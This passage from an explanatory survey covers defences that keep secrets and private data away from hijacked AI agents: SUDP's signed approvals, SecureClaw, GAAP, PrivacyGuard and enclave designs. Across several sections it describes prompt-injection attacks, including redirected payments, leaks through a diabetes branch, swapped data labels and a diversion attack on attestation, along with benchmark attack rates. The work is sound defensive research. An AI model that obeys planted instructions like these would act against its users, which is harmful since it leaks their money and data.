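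o = (act, bind, valid)

The first part, *act*, gives the type of operation, its details and the secret it needs. Here it means "use the payment key to send 500 euros to the letting agency's account, ending in 4821". The *bind* part names the intermediary as the only party that may carry out the approved operation. If a secret had to leave the intermediary, *bind* would also name its recipient. The *valid* part sets an expiry time and the number of permitted uses, which is one for this payment.

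The approval then goes through these steps:

1. The intermediary generates a random token r, which works once and lasts a few minutes. It sends o, r and the salt to the tenant's phone.
2. The phone shows the amount and the full account details, and the tenant approves the payment with a fingerprint.
3. The phone computes a short value β, and the passkey signs it. During the same fingerprint check, the passkey evaluates its PRF so that the phone can derive W again.
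4. The phone sends the intermediary a grant, which contains o, r, the passkey's identifier, W and the signature. Encryption protects W all the way to the intermediary.

The value β ties the approval to one operation and one occasion:

β = H(label, r, H(o))

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that have the same output. The label marks the value's purpose, so that a signature made for one purpose cannot be used for another. Changing any detail of the payment changes H(o) and therefore β. Using a new token r also changes β.

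If the phone has no direct connection to the intermediary, it can encrypt the grant and let the agent carry it. The phone must first confirm that the encryption key belongs to the intermediary. Otherwise an attacker could substitute their own key, open the grant and read W.

### Use: redeeming the grant

When the grant arrives, the intermediary deletes r from its list of unused tokens, and refuses the grant if r is not on the list or has expired. It checks that the grant has not expired and that *bind* names the intermediary. It then recomputes β from the o and r it received, and checks the tenant's signature against the public key it recorded at setup.

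If every check succeeds, the intermediary uses W to decrypt K and K to decrypt the stored secrets. It picks out the payment key, sends the payment to the bank and erases the keys from memory. The bank receives an ordinary request, so it doesn't need to change its systems. The agent gets only the released result, such as "payment accepted" with a reference number.

The protocol guarantees that this result contains none of the stored secrets, but it does not check whether the bank's reply contains other sensitive data or a newly created access token, so the approved operation has to specify what the intermediary may pass on. If the operation is to sign a document, the approval must fix the exact text and the intended recipient. Otherwise, the agent could use the signature elsewhere.

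### Why changing the payee fails

Now suppose an attacker controls the agent and wants the 500 euros to go to an account ending in 9907. Call the altered payment o′. If the attacker replaces o with o′ after the tenant has approved, the intermediary computes:

β′ = H(label, r, H(o′))

The account numbers differ, so H(o′) differs from H(o), and β′ differs from the β that the tenant signed. The signature therefore doesn't match, so the intermediary refuses before it decrypts anything. It has also used up r, so the attacker can't try again with the same approval.

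An attacker can't repeat the agency's payment by resending the original grant, because r is no longer on the list. Attaching the old signature to a new r also fails, because β depends on r. To produce a valid signature for o′, the attacker would need the private key inside the passkey.

Yu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that an attacker gets the intermediary to accept an unapproved operation or the same token twice:

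N·ε(sig) + ε(cr) + q²/2^λ

N is the number of registered passkeys, ε(sig) is the chance of forging a signature, and ε(cr) is the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. The last term accounts for the chance that two random tokens are identical, where q is the number of requests and λ is the token's length in bits. With 128-bit tokens and a million requests, that term is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷, which is negligible.

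The attacker's best option is to propose the wrong payee from the start. The tenant's phone then shows the account ending in 9907, and if the tenant approves, every check passes and the money goes to the attacker. A tenant who has never paid the agency before may not know which account number is right.

The proof also assumes an honest intermediary. W unlocks K, and K unlocks every secret in the store, so the cryptography does not restrict the intermediary to the payment key; only its program does. A dishonest intermediary could take any of the tenant's secrets once the tenant approved a single payment.

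### Repeated operations and exported secrets

One signature can also approve an ordered list of operations. For frequent, low-risk requests, the user can issue a standing grant, which allows unlimited uses until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest one for the key that the agent uses to call its language model, since those calls are frequent and similar.

A standing grant weakens the protection against stolen disks, because the intermediary has to keep W until the grant expires. The paper's proof about stolen disks covers the encrypted store but not a saved copy of an active grant. An intermediary that wrote active grants to the same disk would store the unlocking key next to the secrets it unlocks. The intermediary should therefore keep active grants only in memory, even if the tenant then has to approve them again after a restart.

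Sometimes a secret has to leave the intermediary, such as when the tenant moves to another password store. The intermediary then encrypts the secret for the recipient that the user approved. The agent can carry the encrypted secret but cannot read it. If the user names the agent itself as the recipient, the agent can read the secret and the protection ends, so Yu and colleagues require the approval screen to make this clear.

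### How SUDP compares with other designs

Yu and colleagues compare SUDP with ten other approaches. The baseline is the common practice of giving the agent a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. The comparison also covers HashiCorp Vault, a secret manager that can issue temporary credentials to agents; Aegis, a credential-injecting proxy; and IronClaw, a secure environment for running agents. It also includes a proxy like Aegis that Anthropic recommends in its guidance for deploying agents securely, and calls it the Claude Agent SDK proxy.

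The other five are Authenticated Delegation, SAGA, OIDC-A, HDP and Agentic JWT. They record or limit what a user has delegated to an agent, but the agent still holds authority it can reuse.

In the table below, "partly" means a system is said to have the property but needs outside technology or an optional configuration to provide it. The last column shows whether the design works with any agent software, a practical matter rather than one of the seven security properties.

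| Approach | Hijacked agent | Stolen storage | Working memory | Key rotation | Verifiable approval | Bound to one operation | Limits on use | Any agent software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| HashiCorp Vault | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Aegis | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Agent SDK proxy | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
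| IronClaw | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Authenticated Delegation | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| SAGA | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| OIDC-A | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| HDP | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Agentic JWT | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| SUDP | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

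SUDP's good marks are to be expected, since its designers chose the properties and rated the systems. They worked from public documentation and stress that a "no" often means a system was built for a different purpose. The comparison is still useful because it reveals a gap. Aegis and IronClaw keep the secret from a hijacked agent but do not tie the user's approval to a particular operation. SAGA and Agentic JWT partly tie approvals to operations, but the agent holds credentials it can reuse.

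The comparison leaves out 1Password and CB4A. 1Password for Claude asks for the user's approval, but it covers a login and whatever the agent then does on the website. SecureClaw, Ma and Schmid's design, also approves exact requests, though its main purpose is to protect private data.

### Speed, key rotation and the need for hardware

SUDP adds very little computing time. Yu and colleagues ran each operation 100 times on one machine. A direct call with a bearer token took an average of 0.45 milliseconds, compared with 1.21 milliseconds through SUDP. Under a standing grant, the intermediary's part of each later call took at most 0.52 milliseconds. The test used a software imitation of a passkey and no human user, so it left out the slowest step, the user's approval. A tenant who needs five seconds to read the screen and touch the sensor takes more than 4,000 times as long as the measured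 SUDP call.

The protection from key rotation depends partly on the outside service. The intermediary encrypts its store with a new key K whenever the contents change, but a stolen payment key keeps working until the bank revokes it. Spare passkeys, which the user has registered but never uses, are another weak point. The intermediary renews a passkey's W only when the user changes the store with that passkey, so an old W stolen from a spare passkey can stay useful for years. The recommended fix is to renew spare passkeys on a schedule.

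SUDP needs hardware, such as an enclave, only to protect the intermediary's working memory. To make one payment, the intermediary decrypts the whole store, so an attacker who reads its memory at that moment gets the payment key and all the tenant's other secrets. In the default configuration, the attacker also gets the W of every registered passkey, because the store contains copies that let the intermediary re-encrypt K when only one passkey is present.

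## How can an agent work with private data it cannot read?

The agent can work with an opaque reference to the data, which it passes from one step to the next. The intermediary looks up the private value only when it is needed. This is simple for a password, because the agent never has to know its characters. Other private data is harder to hide, because the agent's next step often depends on it. For example, an agent that pays bills has to know when each one is due.

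An agent can work with stand-ins for private data, since blacking the data out removes too much. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a filter between an agent and the company that runs its model. For example, the filter replaces a file path with a stable stand-in that the model can use in a command like a real path. If the filter used the word PATH instead, the model would also lose the file's type and location, which it needs to plan a valid next command.

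### Opaque references in the smart home

*FlowFence* (Fernandes, Paupore and colleagues, 2016) used opaque references to control smart-home apps. Its main example is an app that unlocks the front door when a camera recognises a face. The app also needs internet access to report whether the door is open. Ordinary permissions that let it use both the camera and the internet don't prevent it from sending the pictures to a stranger.

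FlowFence makes developers split such an app in two. The functions that handle pictures run in sandboxes. The rest of the app calls these functions and gets back an opaque reference instead of the result. The reference hides the result's value, type and size, as well as any error. The rest of the app can pass the reference to another sandboxed function, which receives the real data. Because the rest of the app can't examine the data itself, it can't leak a fact indirectly, for example by contacting one website when somebody is at the door and a different one when nobody is.

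FlowFence also labels data with its source, a technique called taint tracking. Each result inherits the labels of everything its function has read. A function can send data out only through trusted interfaces, which check the labels against a list of permitted destinations. In the example, the list allows pictures to go to the door lock and the door's status to go to the internet. A function that tries to send a picture to the internet gets an error.

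One developer took five days to convert three apps to FlowFence, and their average length grew from 232 lines of code to 332. The converted face-recognition app took 4.9 per cent longer to unlock a door. FlowFence does not cover side channels, so a malicious function could still leak information through how long it runs.

The developers of a door app know in advance which function needs the picture, but an AI agent decides such things as it works. If it saw only references to the data, it couldn't tell an invoice from an advertisement. SecureClaw and GAAP solve this problem in different ways.

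### SecureClaw's invoice example

SecureClaw (June 2026) gives the agent a short summary with each reference. In Ma and Schmid's example, an agent has to read an invoice and email it to the person who approves payments.

When the agent asks for the invoice, SecureClaw's gateway puts the full text in the data store and creates a reference:

reference = HMAC-SHA256(k, nonce ‖ session ‖ object)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that combines an input with a secret key, k, to produce a value that nobody can predict without the key. The nonce is a number that the gateway uses only once, and ‖ joins the parts together. The reference contains no encrypted copy of the invoice, so there is nothing to decrypt. For each reference, the data store records which version of the invoice it stands for, who may use it, in which session and until when, and where the invoice may go.

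A hijacked agent could try to guess the references to other documents. Leaving aside any weakness in HMAC itself, its chance of success is at most:

q·N/2^κ

Here q is the number of guesses, N is the number of valid references and κ is their length in bits, which must be at least 128. With a million guesses and a thousand valid 128-bit references, the chance is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

The gateway also returns a summary, such as "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday", which it produces by fixed rules, without a language model. The rules keep up to eight items from each list or record and cut each text field after 512 characters. They replace email addresses, account numbers and web addresses with tokens such as EMAIL_REF_3, and remove certain markers that often accompany prompt injections. Everything else within these limits stays readable, including names and free text, so Ma and Schmid treat the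 summary as declassification, a deliberate release of private information. A planted instruction in ordinary words could also get through.

The agent can now see that the invoice is due on Friday and propose sending it to approver@corp.com. The proposal contains only the invoice's reference, which Ma and Schmid write as INV_42 for readability.

Next comes the preview. The gateway adds details that the agent can't be trusted to supply, such as who is asking and in which session, and puts the whole request, ρ, into a fixed form:

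ρ = (intent, caller, session, inputs, context)

h = HMAC-SHA256(k′, Canon(ρ))

The intent is the type of action, here sending an email. The inputs include INV_42, and the context includes the recipient and the invoice version. Canon encodes all of this unambiguously, and k′ is another secret key. The policy engine checks the request against its rules and returns an authenticated decision that is valid only for h. In SUDP, the user signs a similar value with a passkey for each operation, whereas SecureClaw applies prewritten rules to decide most requests and requires user confirmation only for high-risk actions.

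In the last step, the commit, the executor recalculates h from the request it is about to carry out. It checks that the approval is genuine, matches h, has not expired and has not been used for another action. If the rules require the user's confirmation, it checks that too. It looks up INV_42 and sends the invoice only after these checks pass. If a hijacked agent has changed the recipient since the preview, h no longer matches and the executor rejects the request.

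The agent can't skip these checks, because only the executor can reach the email service. Ma and Schmid point out that inspecting the details of each call can't replace them, since some actions have no details to inspect. For instance, a command that publishes the current draft might be a single word.

### How well SecureClaw worked

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on three benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 tasks without an attack and 629 attacks in which planted text tries to redirect an agent that handles banking, travel, Slack messages or office work. AgentLeak has 496 attacked tasks and checks whether private values appear in the agent's final answer, in messages between agents or in shared memory. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has 2,000 attacks that use five styles of injected instruction.

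The SecureClaw paper compares its system with an undefended agent and three other defences. IPIGuard and DRIFT work within the agent's software and try to stop planted instructions from steering the agent. Faramesh checks each action before it takes effect. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from July 2024.

| System | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentLeak: tasks with a leak | ASB: successful attacks | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | ASB: tasks completed under attack |
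|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.5% | 94.0% | 91.7% | 70.1% | 0.9% |
| IPIGuard | 15.3% | 78.6% | 99.6% | 65.0% | 22.1% |
| DRIFT | 2.4% | 72.2% | 87.8% | 59.8% | 0.5% |
| Faramesh | 22.9% | 94.0% | 0% | 60.8% | 3.7% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0% | 60.8% | 88.9% |

With SecureClaw, 4 of 629 AgentDojo attacks and none of the 2,000 ASB attacks succeeded, and 16 of 496 AgentLeak tasks leaked data. The true success rate for attacks like those in ASB could still be as high as 0.18 per cent, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval.

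Faramesh's results show why SecureClaw protects reading and acting separately. Faramesh stopped every ASB attack, yet its agent leaked private data exactly as often as the undefended one. Faramesh controls what the agent does, but the agent still reads the data and can repeat it to other agents.

Without an attack, the SecureClaw agent completed fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than the undefended agent, 59 compared with 68. Under attack it completed more, 56.6 per cent compared with 47.2 per cent, because fewer attacks diverted it from its tasks. Its high completion rate on ASB is also partly due to the safe alternatives it suggests after a refusal. The protection adds little delay, since a policy check took about 15 milliseconds, while a call to a language model takes 500 to 2,000.

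The test software helped SecureClaw by replacing tokens such as EMAIL_REF_3 with the real addresses before passing the agent's output to tools or scoring it. In separate AgentDojo runs, the agent completed 55 of the 97 ordinary tasks with this replacement and 45 without it. A real deployment would also have to fill in the addresses for its tools, but users would see EMAIL_REF_3 in the agent's final answer unless something replaced it there too. On AgentLeak, the software also confirmed the release of final answers automatically, since no user was present to do it.

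### Testing the two protections separately

Ma and Schmid tested which part of SecureClaw prevents leaks by turning off parts one at a time on 48 AgentLeak tasks, 24 with attacks and 24 without. The full system leaked nothing through messages between agents or shared memory, and neither did a version that kept the references but not the executor's checks. When they turned off the references and kept the checks, private values appeared in agents' messages in 5 of the 24 attacked tasks and in shared memory in 2. Four of the 24 tasks without an attack also leaked. The sample is too small to give precise rates, but the results are consistent with the Faramesh result.

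In a test that assumed an attacker controls the agent completely, the executor accepted all four legitimate requests and refused all 25 attacks. Some attacks changed the recipient or the text after approval. Others forged an approval, reused an old one or took one from a different session.

In a separate payment test, the executor blocked four attacks, including one to raise an approved payment from $100 to $10,000 and another to redirect the payment to the attacker. All four succeeded when the executor's checks were switched off.

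Ma and Schmid wrote these attacks for a system they had built. The tests are good evidence that the code does what the design requires in those 25 cases, but weaker evidence of how it would handle attacks they did not think of, such as finding another route to the email service.

### What still gets through

Of the 16 AgentLeak failures, 15 were in the agent's final answer and one was in a message between agents. The summaries release some private information on purpose, and the agent can repeat whatever it has read, though Ma and Schmid don't claim a single cause for the 15 failures in final answers.

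More specific rules would help against the four successful AgentDojo attacks, in which the agent took a permitted action with the wrong person or object. For example, a rule that lets the agent email invoices permits much more than one that lets it email a specific invoice to a specific approver.

SecureClaw can also leak when someone fails to mark a private field, so Ma and Schmid tried a cautious fallback that uses the structure of the records to choose which fields to protect, without access to the correct labels. With this fallback, SecureClaw leaked no protected values in 996 tasks, and the agent completed 85.9 per cent of them.

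GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models, so the later runs matter. Ma and Schmid repeated all 2,000 ASB attacks on four more models:

| Model | Successful attacks without SecureClaw | Successful attacks with SecureClaw | Tasks completed with SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 64.6% | 0% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.4% | 0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not reported | 0% | 94.2% |

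The newer models were still vulnerable without SecureClaw, so better models alone do not explain the zeros. The evidence on leaks is more limited, because Ma and Schmid ran only 50 AgentLeak tasks on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4. They found no leaks in those tasks. Most of the remaining leaks occur in the final answer, which the model writes itself, so a change of model could make the most difference there.

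### GAAP: planning with names instead of values

An intermediary can also hide the data completely while the model plans. CaMeL, a system from 2025, makes the model write its whole plan before it sees the result of any step. When Ma and Schmid adapted CaMeL to run on AgentDojo, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. GAAP, which Stanley and colleagues first released in April 2026, also has the model write a plan but lets it revise the plan along the way.

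In GAAP, the user's private values sit in a store under names such as "phone number" or "date of birth". The model sees the names but not the values. If the tenant asks the agent to send their phone number to the letting agency, the model might write this plan:

1. Look up "phone number".
2. Look up "letting agency email".
3. Send an email to the address from step 2, with the result of step 1 as its text.
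4. If step 3 failed, tell the tenant.

An interpreter, an ordinary program on the tenant's computer, carries out the plan's steps and fills in the values. Each step either calls a tool or chooses between two next steps, and a plan can jump back to an earlier step to repeat it. Stanley and colleagues created this small language for plans because existing tools for tracking data through Python programs miss some of the ways data can move.

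The interpreter labels the result of step 1 "phone number" and gives the same label to anything a later step derives from it. Before each call to an outside service, it checks whether the tenant has allowed data with those labels to go to that recipient, and prompts the tenant if it has no stored decision.

Data can also leak through the choice between two steps. In one of the attacks that Stanley and colleagues tested, the agent reads a planted instruction to make one tool call if the user has diabetes and a different one if not. Neither call contains the diagnosis, but an attacker who can see which call the agent made learns whether the user has diabetes. GAAP therefore labels every step after such a choice with the data that determined the choice, until the two paths meet again. It protects the error replies from blocked calls in the same way.

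The interpreter also has to know who receives what. An email reaches both its recipient and the company that runs the email service, and a file saved online reaches the storage company. GAAP gets this information from short descriptions of each tool, which Stanley and colleagues say take minutes to write. Without a description, GAAP assumes the broadest possible sharing. To email one file of feedback scores, it would prompt the user to share all their files with everyone the email service can reach, instead of naming the file and the recipient. A wrong description can undermine the protection, so Stanley and colleagues want users or an open-source community to check the descriptions.

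GAAP uses a disclosure log to track private data across tasks. Each entry records which private item was sent, to whom, when and in which call. When a service later returns data, GAAP labels the reply with every private item the service has received, except those that the tool's description rules out. For example, if the description says that a restaurant's confirmation can include the dishes ordered but never the password, GAAP leaves the password off the label.

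The log covers only disclosures made through GAAP. If the tenant emails a passport scan to the agency by hand, GAAP has no record that the agency has it. GAAP will still prompt the tenant before forwarding the agency's reply to someone else, but it can't warn the tenant that the reply may contain the passport number.

Some tasks require a model to read private data. A GAAP plan can show a result to the planning model, which then writes a new plan. The user must agree to this first, because the company that runs the model will receive the data. Every step of the new plan carries that result's labels. A plan can also pass data to a separate model, again with permission, and get back an answer of a set type. *SPA* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the separate model has no tools and no memory of the plan and must answer in a fixed format.

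### How well GAAP worked

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with seven attacks on 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6-Sol. They planted four attacks in files or listings the agent would read and three in the earlier conversation. No attack obtained private data that the user had not agreed to share.

All seven attacks succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five succeeded on some tasks when a second model had to approve the agent's tool calls. Five succeeded against Conseca, in which a model given only trusted information writes rules for the agent.

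An attacker can tell the agent to use the value stored as "social security number" whenever it needs the user's phone number. A model that checks the resulting email may miss the substitution because the email has a number where a phone number belongs. GAAP labels the value with the name the plan used to look it up, so it checks the permission for the social security number.

Twenty tasks is a small sample, and two of the attacks could apply to only two tasks each. But GAAP's claim rests mainly on its design, in which the interpreter blocks a disclosure without having to recognise it as an attack. The test checks whether the program implements that design correctly.

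GAAP's effect on ordinary work depends on how much the agent has to adapt. GAAP completed about as many of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as the unprotected agent, but did 10 per cent worse on AgentDyn's 60 tasks, which have more unexpected turns. In both tests, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results show the effect of planning in advance but not of refusals. On the researchers' own 20 tasks, where permissions did apply, GAAP completed two fewer than the unprotected agent, and neither failure came from a denied permission.

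Several failures came from instructions that the model wrote in advance and that did not fit what happened later. In one task, the plan had the separate model find the latest email about resetting a password. That model picked an email from an unsafe sender, and the rest of the plan used the sender's address without checking it. In another task, the plan ruled out repeating a purchase at the checkout. The shop then required a one-time code and a second attempt, but the agent did not try again.

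GAAP is also slow and expensive. Running the two public benchmarks cost $80.78 instead of $28.25, and a task took 188 seconds on average instead of 28. Much of the extra cost comes from writing steps for situations that never arise. In a separate experiment with 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task.

GAAP doesn't protect private data in prompts, and it doesn't control actions that disclose nothing, such as deleting a file. SecureClaw would check a deletion against its rules. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with systems that control actions.

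### Agents that operate screens

SecureClaw and GAAP get their data from tools, often in labelled fields. Many apps have no such interface, so some agents work from screenshots, which they send to a model in the cloud. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) describes software on the user's phone that finds private details in each screenshot and in the user's instruction, and replaces them with references before anything leaves the phone.

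The same detail can look different from one screen to the next. If a delivery goes to 350 5th Avenue, Apt. 24B, New York, a later screen may show "5th Ave." in one place and "Apt. 24B" in another, and a form may require only the city. A system that matches exact text treats these as unrelated. PrivacyGuard splits an address into its parts, matches the fragments to the stored address and gives them the same reference, such as ADDR#2. The model can then tell the phone to type ADDR#2.CITY, and the phone enters "New York". The phone accepts only references it issued in the current session.

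To measure leaks, Yuan and Li used a Qwen model and a Gemini model to try to recover private values from the screens and instructions uploaded in invented five-step sessions. With PrivacyGuard, the models fully or partly recovered 21 to 22 per cent of the values in English and 12 to 14 per cent in Chinese. With AbI, the closest earlier system, they recovered 33 to 35 per cent in English and 70 to 72 per cent in Chinese. PrivacyGuard has to find private details in an image, and any text it misses goes straight to the cloud.

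The references make more tasks possible. Yuan and Li set up ten tasks in the messaging app WeChat that required a hidden phone number, address or part of an address, and ran each three times. The agent completed 17 of 30 runs with the Qwen model and 20 with the Gemini model. When they allowed only exact matches, it completed 8 with Qwen and 7 with Gemini. On AndroidLab, a set of 138 general phone tasks, success rates with four models ranged from 3.6 percentage points below those of an unprotected agent to 2.2 points above. Differences of that size could be due to chance.

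PrivacyGuard can also match a fragment to the wrong address. If the tenant has looked at two flats in the same street and the next screen shows only the street name, PrivacyGuard picks the most recent address that fits. It picked the wrong address in 714 of 6,000 generated cases designed to test such choices. The model can't detect the mistake because it never receives the address.

A more serious limit is that PrivacyGuard assumes the model may try to learn private data but will still carry out the user's task. It relies on other software to control the agent's actions. If a planted instruction makes the model type the placeholder ADDR#2 into an attacker's web form, the phone will fill in the real address unless something else stops it.

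Yuan and Li also ran the software on a Xiaomi phone from 2022, where the agent completed 14 of 16 tasks. Preparing each upload took about 1.4 seconds, most of it spent recognising the text on the screen.

### What the model sees and what it can no longer do

| | SecureClaw | GAAP | PrivacyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | References and short summaries | Names of stored items, and any results the user lets it read | Screens with references in place of the private details found |
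| What fills in the real value | The executor, after checking the exact action | The interpreter, after checking the recipient | The phone, when it carries out the model's instruction |
| Where a hijacked model can send private data | Wherever the rules allow | Wherever the user has agreed to send it | Anywhere, unless other software prevents it |
| Work that becomes difficult | Tasks that depend on long texts, long lists or hidden account numbers | Reacting to a surprise without permission to read it | Reasoning about a hidden value, such as whether two addresses are close together |

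A model can't proofread a letter or tell whether a landlord's message sounds like a fraud without reading the text. Decisions with only a few possible outcomes are easier to accommodate. One system tested in *MAS-Guard* (2026) gives the planning model references in place of all outside data. When the plan has to branch, the system shows the model only a yes or no, or one value from a fixed list.

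The tenant's income check is a decision of this kind, but neither SecureClaw's summaries nor a simple GAAP plan handles it well. A SecureClaw summary of a bank statement would list up to eight transactions. These could reveal the names of shops and doctors to the model but still be too few for it to work out a month's income.

A GAAP plan could compare "monthly income" with 3,600 euros and email the result to the agency. Because the result depends on the income, GAAP would prompt the tenant for permission to share "monthly income" with the agency. GAAP's permissions apply to a named item and a recipient, so this permission would also let a hijacked agent send the agency the exact figure. To avoid this, the tenant needs a separate tool that does the calculation and returns only "condition met" or "condition not met". If the tool's description gives that answer its own label, the tenant can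 agree to share the answer without sharing the income.

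## What does an enclave add, and where does it fail?

If a company hosts the income-checking tool on rented servers, an enclave is meant to hide the tenant's bank records from the company's administrators and the cloud provider. It also gives the tenant evidence of which program handles the records.

### How the enclave gets the bank records

Suppose the company's server stores the tenant's bank records in encrypted form, and only the tenant's phone has the key. The enclave then gets the key in five steps:

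1. Isolation: the server loads the income checker into an enclave. From then on, the processor stops the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) from reading or changing the enclave's memory.
2. Measurement: the hardware calculates a hash of the exact program it loaded. If anyone changes a single character of the program, the measurement changes too.
3. Attestation: the phone sends the enclave a random number. The hardware signs a document that contains this number, the measurement and a hash of the certificate for the enclave's encrypted connection. The signature traces back to the hardware's maker.
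4. Verification: the phone checks the signature and compares the measurement with one it has approved. The random number rules out an old document, and the certificate hash ties the document to the connection. The phone also checks that debugging is off, because debugging lets the operator look inside.
5. Key release: if every check succeeds, the phone sends the key over the encrypted connection. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

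The enclave can now decrypt the records, calculate the income and return "condition met". Xie, Wu and colleagues point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) that the guarantee depends on the checking software as well as the enclave. A phone app that skips step 4 would send the key to any server.

### Processes, virtual machines and graphics processors

Enclaves differ in how much they enclose, and everything inside has to be trustworthy.

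| Kind | Examples | What it protects | Code the tenant must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process enclave | Intel SGX | Selected parts of one program | Those parts and the processor's own code |
| Confidential virtual machine | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine | The program, its operating system and libraries, and the processor's firmware |
| Confidential graphics processor | Nvidia H100 | Data and models in the graphics processor's memory | The graphics processor's firmware and the virtual machine that uses it |

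A process enclave suits the income check, which needs only a short program. A confidential virtual machine is easier to adopt because existing software runs in it unchanged, but a flaw anywhere in its operating system could expose the records. A confidential graphics processor matters only if a large AI model has to read the private data.

The processor's own code varies in size too. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) report in *AgenTEE* that Arm's design relies on about 27,000 lines of trusted firmware and no longer requires trust in a hypervisor of about 300,000 lines. Neither figure includes the software inside the virtual machine.

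### AEGIS: a router that cannot read what it carries

Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, which runs part of an API router in an enclave. It is not Aegis, the credential-injecting proxy in SUDP's comparison. An API router, such as LiteLLM, is a gateway to AI models. An ordinary router decrypts each request and encrypts it again, so its operator can read everything and change the replies.

A dishonest operator could scan the traffic for passwords, rewrite a command the model sends to the agent, or replace the name of a software package with that of a malicious lookalike. An operator who does this only when a certain keyword appears will probably pass an inspection.

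In AEGIS, the enclave decrypts the client's connection, relays requests and replies unchanged, and holds the list of permitted destinations. The untrusted host still checks who the customer is, chooses an account with the model company, and handles billing. The host and enclave exchange 18 fields in two kinds of call, and none of these fields can carry a network address or the text of a request. The host can name a destination on the list but cannot add one to it.

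A small program on the user's computer verifies the enclave before sending anything. Other enclave-based routers let the client check only after it has sent the request, which is too late to keep the text private if the check fails.

In the tests, all four attacks succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The enclave also refused unknown destinations and did not follow a redirect to an attacker's server. When Xie and colleagues recorded a live exchange as it crossed the host, they found only encrypted data. The design leaves attacks on the hardware out of scope, so these tests show that the program works as designed, provided the hardware does too.

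An enclave adds little delay compared with a model call, which takes about a second. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a short request, and the same code outside an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave itself added 2.0. Delays were longer for large requests, at 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. Opening a verified connection takes another 12 milliseconds.

The relay has 851 lines of code, few enough for an outsider to review. To test this, Xie and colleagues planted ten security flaws in it and asked two AI coding agents to look for them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. Because the researchers wrote the flaws themselves, the result is weak evidence of how well the agents would find flaws that a malicious author has tried to hide.

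AEGIS does not hide the size or timing of messages, and an observer can use these to partly reconstruct a model's streamed reply. The income check has a simpler version of this problem. "Condition not met" is four characters longer than "condition met", so the host could learn the answer from the length of the encrypted reply. Padding both answers to the same length prevents this.

### Enclosing the whole agent

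AEGIS protects the agent's messages on their way to the model company, but the agent itself runs elsewhere. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, which puts many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and connects it to a confidential graphics processor for the model. The agents share a virtual machine because each one takes about 18 seconds to start and an AMD server can run only about 500 of them, though giving each agent its own would be simpler.

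Omega uses three of the privilege levels that AMD's hardware provides within a virtual machine. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the platform that manages the agents and checks their actions runs below it, and the agents run at the lowest. A hijacked agent therefore can't switch off the component that compares its tool calls with the user's rules. But the agents share one platform, so a flaw in it could expose all of them.

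Omega's attestation also covers the agent's model, added training and tools, which all affect its behaviour and may come from different companies. Measuring everything before each action would be too slow, so Omega takes a single measurement of the parts that rarely change and reuses it.

AgenTEE, from Abdollahi and colleagues, puts the agent, the model and outside apps in separate confidential virtual machines on the user's own device. Each company verifies the virtual machine before sending its model or code there. AgenTEE mainly protects these companies' property from one another and from the device. The user has to trust the device's ordinary operating system, which handles everything the user types. Still, a bank could use such a design to supply an income checker as an app, and the agent would see only the checker's answer.

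No processor with Arm's design is on sale yet, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype on a small development board. AgenTEE was at most 5.14 per cent slower than ordinary separate processes, based on the median of nine queries. The board was slow, so a chatbot query to a small Llama model took 290 seconds with AgenTEE and 278 without it.

An agent inside an enclave can still follow a planted instruction, so it needs an intermediary that limits what it can see and do.

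### What attestation leaves unproven

Attestation lets the phone verify that a certain kind of hardware loaded a certain program. It also identifies the firmware version, as Forough and colleagues note, so the phone can reject a server that lacks security updates. The tenant might easily mistake attestation for proof of four other things.

The program may be wrong. A checker that misreads "3.600" as three point six will do so inside an enclave too, and its attestation will still be valid. A bug could also let an attacker take control of the program after it has loaded, without changing the measurement.

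The output may reveal too much. A program that sends the agency every transaction can have a valid attestation, because the measurement only identifies the program. Somebody has to read the code to find out what it releases.

The inputs may be false. If the host supplies the bank records, it can supply forged ones. The checker should therefore fetch the records from the bank over its own encrypted connection or verify the bank's signature on them. Even genuine records can mislead, for example if a friend has been paying the tenant a fake salary.

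Attestation identifies the software, but the tenant also needs to know which machine is running it. In a diversion attack, the client verifies a genuine enclave but then encrypts its data to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, none of which prevented this attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

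### Old data that still looks valid

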